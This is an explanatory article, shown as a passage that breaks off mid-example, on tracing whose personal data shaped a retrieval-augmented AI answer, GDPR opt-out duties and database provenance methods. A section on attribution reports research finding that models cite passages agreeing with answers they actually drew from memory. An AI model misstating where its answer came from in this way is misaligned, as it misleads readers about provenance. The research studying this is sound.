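# Tracing which individuals' data shaped an AI-generated answer

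## What does it mean for a person's data to shape an AI-generated answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Much of that knowledge is about people, who can in certain circumstances withdraw consent, object to processing or ask for erasure under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation running the system may then have to work out whose data went into an answer, keep one person's data out of later answers, and show that it did so. This is hard partly because "the answer used her data" can mean at least six things.

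### From document to answer

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance on RAG from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual steps. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, short passages stored and retrieved as single units. Cutting at a fixed length is the simplest method and is fast, but it can split a thought in half. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning getting similar lists. The chunks and their embeddings go into a searchable index.

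When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and a component called the retriever finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings. Many systems also match exact words, which is more reliable for names and identifiers, and merge the two rankings. A reranking model may then reorder the results and drop some of them, and other tools may trim or summarise the rest. The remaining text joins the question in the context, which is all the text available to the model that writes the answer. The number of chunks falls quickly during this process. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a typical pipeline over Wikipedia that retrieved 30 chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each question, reranked them and passed five to the model.

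The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that the system assembles the context afresh each time and that the retrieved text does not change the model's weights. Personal data can also be present in the model's parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and is separate from the context.

In newer, agentic RAG systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so one answer can rest on several rounds of retrieval. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) adds database queries and code execution to the possible inputs, and concludes that an answer's origin is often a process spanning several sources.

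### Three notes about one landlord

Suppose a tenants' charity keeps notes of its conversations with tenants, and a caseworker asks the charity's RAG assistant which landlords have ignored repairs. The assistant names Rook Properties.

Three notes are relevant to the answer. Amina told the charity directly that Rook Properties had ignored repairs. Ben reported that 12 Mill Lane was never repaired. Chloe mentioned, perhaps in a conversation about something else, that Rook Properties owns 12 Mill Lane. Amina's note is enough for the answer, and so are Ben's and Chloe's together, though neither is enough alone. Database researchers have an algebra for writing down such combinations, and they call a set of inputs that is enough on its own a witness, so this answer has two witnesses.

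An ideal model that read perfectly and had no other information would behave like this:

| Notes in the context | Landlord named |
|---|---|
| Amina, Ben and Chloe | Rook Properties |
| Ben and Chloe | Rook Properties |
| Amina and Chloe | Rook Properties |
| Amina and Ben | Rook Properties |
| Amina only | Rook Properties |
| Ben only | none |
| Chloe only | none |

### Six claims that are easy to confuse

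If one of the three asks whether their words shaped the answer, the charity might have any of these in mind:

- The charity stored the note.
- The search retrieved it.
- The model had it in its context.
- The note supports the answer.
- Removing the note would change the answer.
- The model had learned the same information in training.

Each can hold while the next fails.

**Stored, but not retrieved.** Chloe's note is the most likely to be missed. It contains an owner and an address but nothing about repairs, so its embedding may be far from the question's. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes this as a built-in weakness of similarity search, because passages can be logically related without being close in meaning. Better training may not fully fix this. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the embedding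 limits how many different sets of top results queries can produce. The leading embedding models of the time also failed on a set of very simple queries built for the paper. Some combinations of notes may therefore be impossible to retrieve together, however the caseworker words the question.

A system can retrieve a person's data without passing it to the model. In the pipeline that Wallat and colleagues built, 25 of every 30 retrieved chunks never reached the model. If Ben's note ranked eleventh in such a system, the charity's software would have searched and scored his data, but the model would have written its answer without it. Anyone tracing the answer from a log of search results alone would wrongly conclude that Ben's data had shaped it.

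**In the context, but not supporting the answer.** Suppose Chloe's and Amina's notes reach the context but Ben's does not. Without Ben's note, Chloe's note about who owns 12 Mill Lane is not evidence about repairs, so only Amina's note supports the answer.

Whether a source supports an answer is itself a matter of judgement. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, list three common tests: an exact match, a valid paraphrase, and entailment, meaning that the answer follows from the source. They note that entailment in ordinary language is only approximate reasoning. For example, a house may have gone unrepaired because nobody asked for repairs, not because the landlord ignored them. A more serious problem is that a checker that takes one passage at a time will find no support in either Ben's note or Chloe's, even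 though the two together support the answer. Worledge and colleagues let different sources support different clauses of a sentence, but that does not help here. "Rook Properties has ignored repairs" cannot be divided into a clause supported by Ben's note and another supported by Chloe's, and the address that links the notes never appears in the answer.

**A person's data can support an answer without being needed for it.** When Amina's, Ben's and Chloe's notes are all in the context, the charity can remove any one of them without changing the answer. Testing by removing one note at a time would therefore suggest that nobody's data mattered, although these three notes are all the evidence there is. Rook Properties disappears from the answer only when the charity removes Amina's note together with one of the others.

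This situation arises in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes documents collected for a single query as prone to overlap, and *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among sources, treats it as normal for sources to overlap and to complement each other. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced or duplicated single passages and reran the model on questions that require combining facts. Removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one. Although such questions nominally need both passages, the model could presumably often fill a single gap from elsewhere in the context or from memory.

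An answer can depend on a person's data that the model did not learn in training. Suppose the only relevant note is one Amina gave last week. A model trained last year cannot have learned it, so the assistant cannot name Rook Properties without the note. RAG is meant for this case. The opposite case is awkward for the charity. If a local newspaper printed Amina's complaint and the model trained on that article, the assistant might name Rook Properties even if the store held no notes.

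Even then, a model may not use what it has learned. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from memory or from retrieved passages by replacing a value in the passages, typically a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have drawn on memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory even though the passages were available. One model with about 7 billion parameters could produce 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. The rates depend on the size of the alteration. The same model drew on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false date was two to five years off, and for 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these rates are not estimates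 for today's leading systems.

The six claims do not form a ranking in which each claim implies all those below it. A note can change an answer without supporting it. In a system that passes five chunks to the model, an irrelevant note in fifth place keeps out the sixth chunk, which might be Ben's. In an agentic system, a note that the model reads in the first round can determine what it searches for in the second. Jain and Vedam found that adding a second copy of a passage often left the answer unchanged but still affected how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

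### Supporting an answer and producing it

Several of these confusions involve a distinction that Worledge and colleagues drew between two research traditions that both use the word "attribution". One looks for corroborating sources, which support the answer. Whether a source corroborates a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and even a document that no model has ever processed can do so. The other tradition looks for contributing sources, which influenced the model's output. Establishing contribution requires comparing the output with what the model would have produced without the source. Worledge and colleagues defined contribution for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained on everything else. Later work applies the same idea to passages in the model's context.

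Wallat and colleagues combine the two in their definition of a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. The last condition usually goes unchecked. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct and the reader can verify it, but it misstates where the answer came from. This is usually called post-rationalisation.

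To test whether this happens, the same researchers took short phrases that Command R+ had supported with citations, pasted them into other documents and asked again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is no evidence for anything, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it. The 57% is evidence that the behaviour exists, but it is a poor guide to how common it is in normal use because the researchers had altered the documents. The substitution test in *Cited but Unused* comes closer to measuring how often it happens. In the four models that cited sources reliably, Abbas and colleagues found citations on 89% to 100% of the claims that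 came from memory, about the same as for claims that came from the passages.

A list of sources under an answer is therefore a weak record of where the answer came from. Silvello observes that scholars use citations to verify claims, give credit and record provenance (where information came from), but that work on language models has concentrated almost entirely on verification. A caseworker at the charity can use a footnote to Amina's note to check the claim, but can't tell from it whether her note produced the answer. Ben's note could also have influenced the answer without being cited.

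### The never-stored comparison

One standard doesn't require choosing among the six claims. If Amina opts out, the charity's assistant should from then on behave like an otherwise identical copy that was never given her note.

Answers can still name the landlord, Rook Properties, and pass the comparison, because the second copy still has Ben's and Chloe's notes and can name it too. If the charity blocked every mention of Rook Properties to be safe, it would fail the comparison by removing too much, since it would also suppress what Ben and Chloe contributed.

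Deleting the note may also not be enough. Tang and colleagues describe systems that group chunks, have a model summarise each group, and search the summaries as well as the chunks. A summary written while Amina's note was in the store could still contain her complaint after the note is deleted. Such summaries are derived data, like embeddings and saved answers, and the second copy would contain no derived data that came from her.

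Language models can word the same answer differently from one run to the next, so the comparison is between the ranges of answers the two copies give, and a single pair of answers is weak evidence. The comparison also depends on what counts as the system. If the charity had trained its model further on its own notes, the second copy would need a differently trained model, which is far more expensive to produce than an index with one note missing.

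### Tracing, excluding and proving

An organisation facing an opt-out may have three jobs, and evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

Tracing means explaining an answer the assistant has already given. To trace an answer from last month, the charity needs a record of the chunks in the context, the model version and the settings used at the time. It can then rerun the question with different notes removed. Three notes make eight combinations, but thirty make over a billion, so researchers have developed attribution scores that estimate influence from far fewer runs. Without such reruns, a log of sources supports only a limited claim. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, the log makes the model's input transparent, but how the output arises from that input remains opaque.

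To exclude Amina from future answers, the charity has to find everything that holds her data, including notes about other tenants that mention her, and stop it from reaching the model. This requires a complete map from people to chunks and derived data, but the charity doesn't need to know whether her note ever influenced an answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz considers this manageable for the store, where software can address and delete entries one by one, but describes people's rights over data inside the model itself as a largely unsolved problem.

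Proving the exclusion to Amina is a separate problem, because she cannot see inside the system and can learn very little from its answers. If the assistant still names Rook Properties, Ben's and Chloe's data may be the reason. If it stops, the search may simply have missed her note that day. The charity would have to offer evidence about the process, such as a record of what the store contained and what the system retrieved from it, along with some reason to believe the record is complete and unaltered.

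The jobs can also conflict. A log that preserves every past context makes tracing possible, but it also creates another copy of what Amina told the charity.

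## What must an organisation be able to show after someone opts out?

The GDPR calls the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data the controller. In the landlord example, the controller is the tenants' charity, which must be able to show that it follows the law. After Amina opts out, the charity should be able to show what she had agreed to, when she changed her mind, what it then did with her data, and its reasons for keeping any of it. No provision requires the charity to trace every answer to the people whose notes shaped it, but some come close in particular situations, and the charity can't meet others without knowing where her data went.

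### Withdrawal, objection and erasure

The right Amina can use depends on the charity's legal basis for processing her note. If the basis is her consent, she can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason, and Article 7 requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. If the charity relies on its legitimate interests or on a task in the public interest, she has to object under Article 21. Her objection needs grounds relating to her particular situation, such as a fear that her landlord will recognise her story. The charity must then stop processing the note unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

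Erasure is a separate right under Article 17. The charity must delete Amina's data if she withdraws consent and it has no other legal ground for the processing, or if she objects and it has no overriding grounds. Other reasons for erasure include the charity no longer needing the data or having processed it unlawfully. An exception could easily apply here. If the charity needs Amina's note for a court case against Rook Properties, it can keep the note for that case, but the exception doesn't justify leaving the note in the assistant.

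Consent is for specific purposes. Amina may have agreed that the charity could use her note to help with her own repairs, without imagining software that searches it on behalf of other tenants. The Datenschutzkonferenz tells controllers to check whether turning text into embeddings still serves the original purpose, since this is done to prepare the text for a language model and make it searchable by meaning. Amina could also withdraw consent for the assistant alone and remain a client. A single yes or no would not record that, so the charity needs to store her choice for each purpose.

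Under Article 7(3), processing that was lawful before she withdrew consent stays lawful, so the charity did nothing wrong when the assistant used her note last month. However, storage is also processing. If the charity saved an answer that contains her complaint, it needs a legal ground for keeping that answer now. Its records therefore have to show which processing happened before she withdrew and which happened afterwards.

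The charity may have less time than it expects to act on a withdrawal of consent. Article 12 gives controllers one month, extendable by two, to tell people what they have done about requests under Articles 15 to 22, but withdrawal of consent is in Article 7, which has no such period. If the charity rebuilt its index once a month and the assistant kept retrieving Amina's note until the next rebuild, the charity would struggle to defend the delay.

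An objection can take longer to settle, because the charity may want to weigh its grounds against Amina's. In the meantime she can ask for restriction under Article 18, which lets the charity keep the note but rules out most other uses. A retrieval filter, which stops marked chunks from reaching the model, works well here. The filter does not satisfy a valid erasure request, because the charity still has the note.

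### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls mostly on the charity, although the wording differs from one article to the next.

| GDPR article | What the charity must do | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2), accountability | Follow principles such as lawfulness, purpose limitation and storage limitation | The charity must be able to demonstrate that it follows them |
| 7(1), consent | Obtain valid consent if it relies on consent | The charity must be able to demonstrate that Amina consented |
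| 7(3), withdrawal | Stop the processing that depended on her consent | Amina only has to withdraw; the charity must be able to show that it stopped |
| 15, access | Confirm whether it processes her data and give her a copy, with information such as purposes and recipients | Amina needs no reason; the charity must prove that a request is unfounded or excessive if it refuses on that ground |
| 17, erasure | Delete her data without undue delay if a listed ground applies | No specific rule; the charity should expect to justify any exception |
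| 19, notification | Tell each recipient of her data about the erasure | No specific rule; the charity should expect to justify a claim that this is impossible or disproportionate |
| 21, objection | Stop, unless it has compelling grounds | Amina explains her situation; the charity must demonstrate its grounds |
| 11, identification | Tell her, if possible, that it cannot identify her | The charity must demonstrate that it cannot |

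The entries for Articles 17 and 19 are inferences from the general duty of accountability, and case law supports them. In a 2023 judgment on Meta's use of personal data, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the controller bears the burden of proving that it processes data lawfully.

It is less clear how strong the proof must be. Article 24 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the nature of the processing and the risk to people. This suggests that a small charity holding repair complaints can offer less proof than a hospital holding psychiatric records. Both would need dated evidence of the request, the entries they found, what they did to each one and whom they told. Neither has to prove mathematically that it isn't using the person's data.

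These duties only partly overlap with the never-stored comparison, which tests whether the assistant behaves like a copy that never had Amina's note. The charity could pass the comparison and still break the law by keeping the note in an archive that the assistant never searches. It could also fail the comparison lawfully, for example if an exception to erasure applied. Article 19 concerns people and organisations outside the system that have already received the data.

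### When the controller cannot identify the person

Suppose the charity removes tenants' names before adding notes to the assistant, and then Amina asks it to delete hers. Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes no longer require it to identify people does not have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If the charity can show that it can't identify Amina, Articles 15 to 20 don't apply unless she provides information that allows it to identify her. Those articles don't cover the right to object, which is in Article 21, but Article 12 allows a controller to refuse an objection if it can show that it can't identify the person.

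Neither provision mentions withdrawal of consent. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, addresses this gap in its guidance for AI developers, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). In the CNIL's view, an organisation doesn't have to retain identifying data in a training dataset solely so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them this before they consented.

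Article 11 is unlikely to help the charity much, because the charity needs names for its casework and the assistant is a good tool for finding people. Amina could say that she complained about Rook Properties in March, and a search for those details would probably turn up her note. The CNIL recommends that controllers tell people in advance what extra information would help to find them, which for training data could be a username or a photograph. The controller can't use that information for anything else.

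### Does any provision require tracing an answer?

Under Article 15, Amina can ask the charity for a copy of her personal data. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, people have rights over the question typed into a RAG system, the output, the source documents and the vector database (the index of embeddings), wherever these contain personal data. Amina can therefore ask for any saved answer that mentions her. But an answer can depend on her note without being about her. "Rook Properties has ignored repairs" contains no information about Amina, even if the assistant produced it only because of her note. Her right to a copy probably doesn't cover that sentence.

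Amina may be able to find out that the assistant retrieved her note. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when and for what purposes staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had done so. If the charity logs every retrieval, Amina could plausibly ask for the same information about her note. The bank already had the logs, and the Court didn't decide that every controller must create them.

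**Sources.** If a controller did not collect data from the person it concerns, Article 15 entitles that person to "any available information as to their source". This provision is at issue in a complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed against OpenAI in April 2024. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) recounts that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI refused to correct or erase it. OpenAI said it could block data in response to prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him. When he asked for access to his data, OpenAI disclosed nothing about what it processed, where the data came from or who had received it.

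Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. But a controller only has to give "available" information, and one that never recorded a source has none to give. The CNIL tried to fix this in a consultation draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), which required developers that scraped the web to keep the addresses of the pages they used. Developers that combined several datasets had to take "traceability measures" so that they could tell each person where their data came from. The CNIL's current guidance drops both requirements. Developers now need "sufficient documentation" of their sources, but the CNIL accepts that the GDPR does not require them to keep every address.

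Even the draft dealt with how data entered a dataset, not how it influenced an answer. It would have helped noyb's complainant find the page with his birthday on it, if there was one, but would not have shown that the page caused ChatGPT's mistake.

The complaint has not settled the question either. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply in June 2024, but noyb thought it was still incomplete. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at the Irish authority had it. The log still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

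Unlike OpenAI, the charity has notes that record who said what, which can create a problem. If the landlord were a person called Mr Rook rather than a company, the complaint would be his personal data too. He could ask where the charity got it, and the accurate reply would be "from Amina". The charity would have to weigh his right to know against her rights and safety.

**Recipients.** Suppose the charity sent the council an answer that included Amina's complaint, and she later has her data erased. Article 19 requires the charity to tell the council about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and to tell Amina who the recipients are if she asks. The charity can't reliably do either without some record of which answers contained her data and where they went. This is an indirect reason to track outputs, and it matters more for an assistant that emails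 outside organisations than for one whose answers only caseworkers see.

The strongest support for tracing comes from a ruling about credit scores, which the Court of Justice of the EU announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

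She relied on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result.

The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her personal data it had used in the decision. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be clear enough, and the complexity of the process did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal trade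 secrets or other people's data, the company has to give that material to the authority or court, which then decides how much she can see.

For such a decision, a list of everything the system had access to is not enough. But the right applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The charity's assistant gives a caseworker information about a landlord and makes no decision about Amina. The right would apply if a council used a RAG system to refuse her emergency housing, and it might still apply if an official approved the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it.

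The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data has the same weakness as removing one note at a time. If the council's system had found two documents that each appeared to show Amina had another home, changing either alone would leave the refusal in place. To give her an accurate account, the council would have to change both together.

### What regulators expect of RAG systems

Regulators mostly treat a document store as an ordinary database with a language model attached. The Datenschutzkonferenz advises controllers to remove or anonymise unneeded personal data before indexing the documents. For the charity, this might mean the assistant gets the address and the complaint but never Amina's name. That would protect her but make her note harder to find when she opts out.

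The Datenschutzkonferenz is more worried that the model may combine a note retrieved from the store with something it learned about the same person in training, and so use the note for a purpose that nobody intended. The output may not show this, and a retrieval log would not show it either, which is one reason the authorities want controllers to consider safeguards when they design the system.

People also need to know whom to ask. The CNIL warns that someone may see their details in an answer and wrongly conclude that the model contains them, when they came from a web search or a document store. Whoever added the document store has to deal with requests about it, whether that is the system's supplier or someone else. Amina should therefore write to the charity about her note, even if the charity rents its model from a large company.

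Guidance on accountability for very large datasets is still at an early stage. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The draft covers data that companies collect from the internet to train models, and excludes an organisation's own data. The EDPB accepts that a company may find it hard to work out whose data it has scraped, and that it is therefore "not obvious" how the company can meet the duty of accountability, but the company must still meet it. A charity that wrote each note itself would have a much weaker case for saying that it didn't know whose data it held.

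Organisations have few enforcement decisions to guide them. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over several GDPR violations connected with ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

The charity's store clearly contains personal data, but authorities disagree about whether the language model's weights do. If the weights contain personal data, whoever controls the model has to answer requests for access and erasure about the model itself. If they don't, people have rights only over the training data, the prompts and the outputs.

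Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the second view in a 2024 discussion paper. In this view, a model holds fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, but no records about anyone. It can produce a sentence about a real person, but it does so by calculating likely words. The commissioner doesn't consider the model a store of personal data, even though someone can sometimes extract training text from it. People can still exercise their rights over the model's output.

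In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be judged case by case. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A company that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support the claim. If an authority finds them inadequate, it can conclude that the company has breached its duty of accountability.

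The CNIL applies this test and concludes that large language models are generally not anonymous, because those trained on public sources can provide information about people, especially public figures. The Datenschutzkonferenz, of which Hamburg is a member, leaves the question open, but it rejects the argument that connecting an unlawfully trained model to a document store makes its training lawful.

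The EDPB's test seems more useful than Hamburg's description of how models work. If a stranger can reliably get a person's medical history out of a model, it makes little practical difference that the model stores it only as relationships between numbers. But the test still leaves a problem of evidence, because an accurate answer about someone may come from memorised text or from patterns in other data. The CNIL acknowledges this, and accepts that developers generally can't at present find everything a model has memorised about a particular person.

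The CNIL therefore accepts an incomplete reply, provided it is honest. A developer should query the model using details the person supplies. If this shows that the model has memorised something, the developer should confirm it and provide examples of the output. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling the person that memorisation is still possible. Developers should also say whether they have changed the training data, the model or both, because deleting a record from the training data does not immediately affect a model already trained on it.

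When someone asks to be erased from a model, the CNIL weighs the risk to that person against the cost to the company. In its first example, a public figure asks a developer to remove them from a large language model that correctly describes their role. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a model built for insurers reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. It could retrain the model periodically to handle several requests at once, or filter the outputs if it can show that the filter is effective and hard to get around. A refusal that is reasonable now may not be as the technology improves.

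Some of this supports a more radical argument, that individual rights are the wrong way to regulate training data. One person's text usually makes very little difference to a large model, and nobody can reliably locate its effect. Much of what a model has learned about Amina may come from things other people wrote. To honour her request, a developer might have to collect more information about her. A system of requests also protects only those who know to ask. On this view, the law should focus on measures developers take to protect everyone, such as removing personal data before training.

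The CNIL's advice partly addresses this. It asks developers to anonymise training data if they can. To stop a system from producing personal data, it prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist can expose the people on it, because if a system stops responding when a particular name comes up, users can infer that the person has probably opted out.

Still, general measures can miss individual harm. A developer with a good average record might never notice the insurance customer's one leaked settlement without a complaint. The argument also applies only to training, so an organisation that has difficulty with the weights should still act on the data in its document store.

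### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The definition of personal data could change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law (law firm Osborne Clarke, *General Data Protection Regulation*, 2025). The Commission wanted the definition to depend more on whether the organisation holding the data could itself identify the person. This might have made it easier for an organisation to argue that notes without names, or embeddings made from them, were not personal data in its hands.

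The member states didn't accept that change. The Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, where noyb counted over 1,000 proposed amendments to the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules in *Ranking* (2026). On 17 November, netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), so the existing text still sets out the charity's duties.

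### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, gives people narrower rights under similar names. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it would normally exclude the tenants' charity but might cover a letting agency. Opting out mainly means telling a business not to sell personal information or share it for targeted advertising. It does not generally stop the business from searching the same information with its own assistant.

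The right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the person. If Amina had complained to a letting agency, she could ask it to delete what she had said, but the right would not cover what Ben had told the agency about her. Under the GDPR, both would be her personal data. The agency would have to pass her request on to its service providers and would normally have 45 days to respond. State regulations also require it to keep records of such requests and its responses for at least two years.

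California's legislators have gone further than Europe's on model weights. A 2024 amendment to the Act specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information.

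## How does a database record which entries produced a result?

A database query is a fixed sequence of operations, so software can follow each row through it and record exactly which rows led to which result. Suppose the tenants' charity has typed the facts from its three notes into tables, with a letter on each row showing which note it came from.

| Table | Row | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Rook Properties | a (Amina) |
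| Unrepaired | 12 Mill Lane | b (Ben) |
| Owners | 12 Mill Lane, Rook Properties | c (Chloe) |

In SQL, the standard database language, the caseworker's question about which landlords have ignored repairs becomes:

```
SELECT landlord FROM complaints
UNION
SELECT owners.landlord
FROM unrepaired JOIN owners
  ON unrepaired.address = owners.address
```

The first line selects every landlord a tenant has complained about directly. The lines after UNION match unrepaired addresses with their owners (a join) and keep only the owner's name. UNION merges the two lists and drops duplicates, so the result is a single row, Rook Properties.

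### Lineage

The simplest record is a list of all source rows that contributed to a result. In *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment*, Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000) called this list the result's lineage and were among the first to define it formally. They were working on data warehouses, which combine data from several sources into tables for analysis.

A companion paper by Cui and Widom, *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, gives the example of an investor with a table of promising industries. An industry qualifies if one of its shares trades above the average price the investor paid and below 40 times earnings. The investor wants to know why "computer" is in the table. That entry's lineage is four rows from three sources: two purchases of one company's shares, that company's latest prices, and its earnings.

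For a single operation, the lineage of a result is the largest set of input rows that meets two conditions: running the operation on those rows produces that result and nothing else, and each row contributes something to it. For a longer query, software applies this definition to one operation at a time, working back from the result to the source tables. Tracing Rook Properties back through the union leads to Amina's row and a row that the join produced. Tracing that row back through the join leads to Ben's row and Chloe's, so the lineage is {a, b, c}.

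If Amina opts out, the charity can see from the lineage that her row contributed, but not whether the answer depends on it. A result that needed all three rows would have the same lineage.

### Why-provenance and where-provenance

Why-provenance records each witness separately. A witness with extra rows added is still enough to produce the result, so strictly speaking Rook Properties has five witnesses: {a}, {b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The last three only add unnecessary rows to {a}. Because of such additions, the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the number of rows in the database.

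Why-provenance avoids this by listing only the sets that the query's operations put together, which here are {a} and {b, c}. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the field, proves that this shorter list is enough because every witness contains at least one set on it. The charity can now see that Amina's row is enough alone and that Ben's and Chloe's rows are enough only together.

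The where-provenance of a value is the set of table cells it was copied from. The name "Rook Properties" comes from a cell in Amina's row and a cell in Chloe's. Ben's row is not included, because the query used his address only to find a match and copied nothing from his row. In *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002) contrast the path by which the database copied a result with the reason the result exists, a distinction they had introduced the year before.

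Where-provenance would be the right way to find a misspelling of the landlord's name, but it would handle opt-outs badly. The charity would conclude that Ben's data played no part, even though the route through Chloe's row depends on it.

Both records also depend on how the programmer writes the query. If the query also returned the address, the programmer could take it from either the table of unrepaired homes or the table of owners. The output would be the same, because the join requires the two addresses to match, but the where-provenance would point to Ben in one case and Chloe in the other. DBNotes, a system that carries users' annotations through queries, has a setting that gathers the sources under all equivalent versions of a query. For why-provenance, a simpler remedy is to keep only the witnesses that contain no smaller witness. Cheney and colleagues show that these witnesses are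 the same however the programmer writes the query, at least for queries without subtraction or totals.

### Provenance polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) also records how the rows combine. It treats each row's letter as a variable, and the database calculates with the letters while it runs the query. The database multiplies the letters of two rows when a join combines them, and adds the letters when several rows merge into one. A filter multiplies a row's letter by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it doesn't.

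The charity's query then works out as follows:

1. The join matches Ben's address with Chloe's and produces the row "12 Mill Lane, Rook Properties", marked b × c, or bc.
2. Dropping the address leaves "Rook Properties", still marked bc. If the company owned another unrepaired house, this step would merge two rows and add their formulas.
3. The union merges this row with Amina's, which gives **a + bc**.

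This formula is the provenance polynomial of the answer. Multiplication means the query used the rows together, and addition means they are alternatives. Green and colleagues suggested the name how-provenance for this kind of record.

In this example the polynomial holds the same information as the two witnesses, but it holds more when a query uses a row twice. Suppose another tenant, Dev, has also complained about Rook Properties (row d), and a programmer wants to find the landlords with at least two complaints. The programmer joins the complaints table to itself but forgets to require that the two complaints be different. The formula for Rook Properties is then (a + d)(a + d), or a² + 2ad + d². The a² shows that the query counted Amina's one complaint as two. The why-provenance would be {a}, {a, d} and {d}, which doesn't show that the query used her row twice.

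Mathematicians call a system with this kind of addition and multiplication a commutative semiring. The order and grouping of terms make no difference, multiplication distributes over addition, 0 and 1 behave as usual, and there is no subtraction. The annotations need to follow these rules because databases constantly rearrange queries to run them faster, for instance by doing a union before a join instead of after it. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of such rearrangements leaves the annotations unchanged exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

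The letters are placeholders, so the charity can replace them with whatever it needs. If it replaces every letter with 1, a + bc becomes 2, the number of ways to reach the answer. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a version for access control in which the letters stand for security levels. Multiplication picks the stricter of two levels, and addition picks the more lenient. If Amina's note is secret, Ben's is confidential and Chloe's is public, the answer is confidential. A caseworker cleared for confidential material can see it because she could have worked it out from Ben's and Chloe's notes.

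### One formula for every opt-out

To remove Amina, the charity sets a to 0:

a + bc → 0 + bc = bc

The formula isn't zero, so the answer survives through Ben and Chloe, and bc is its new provenance. If Ben opts out as well:

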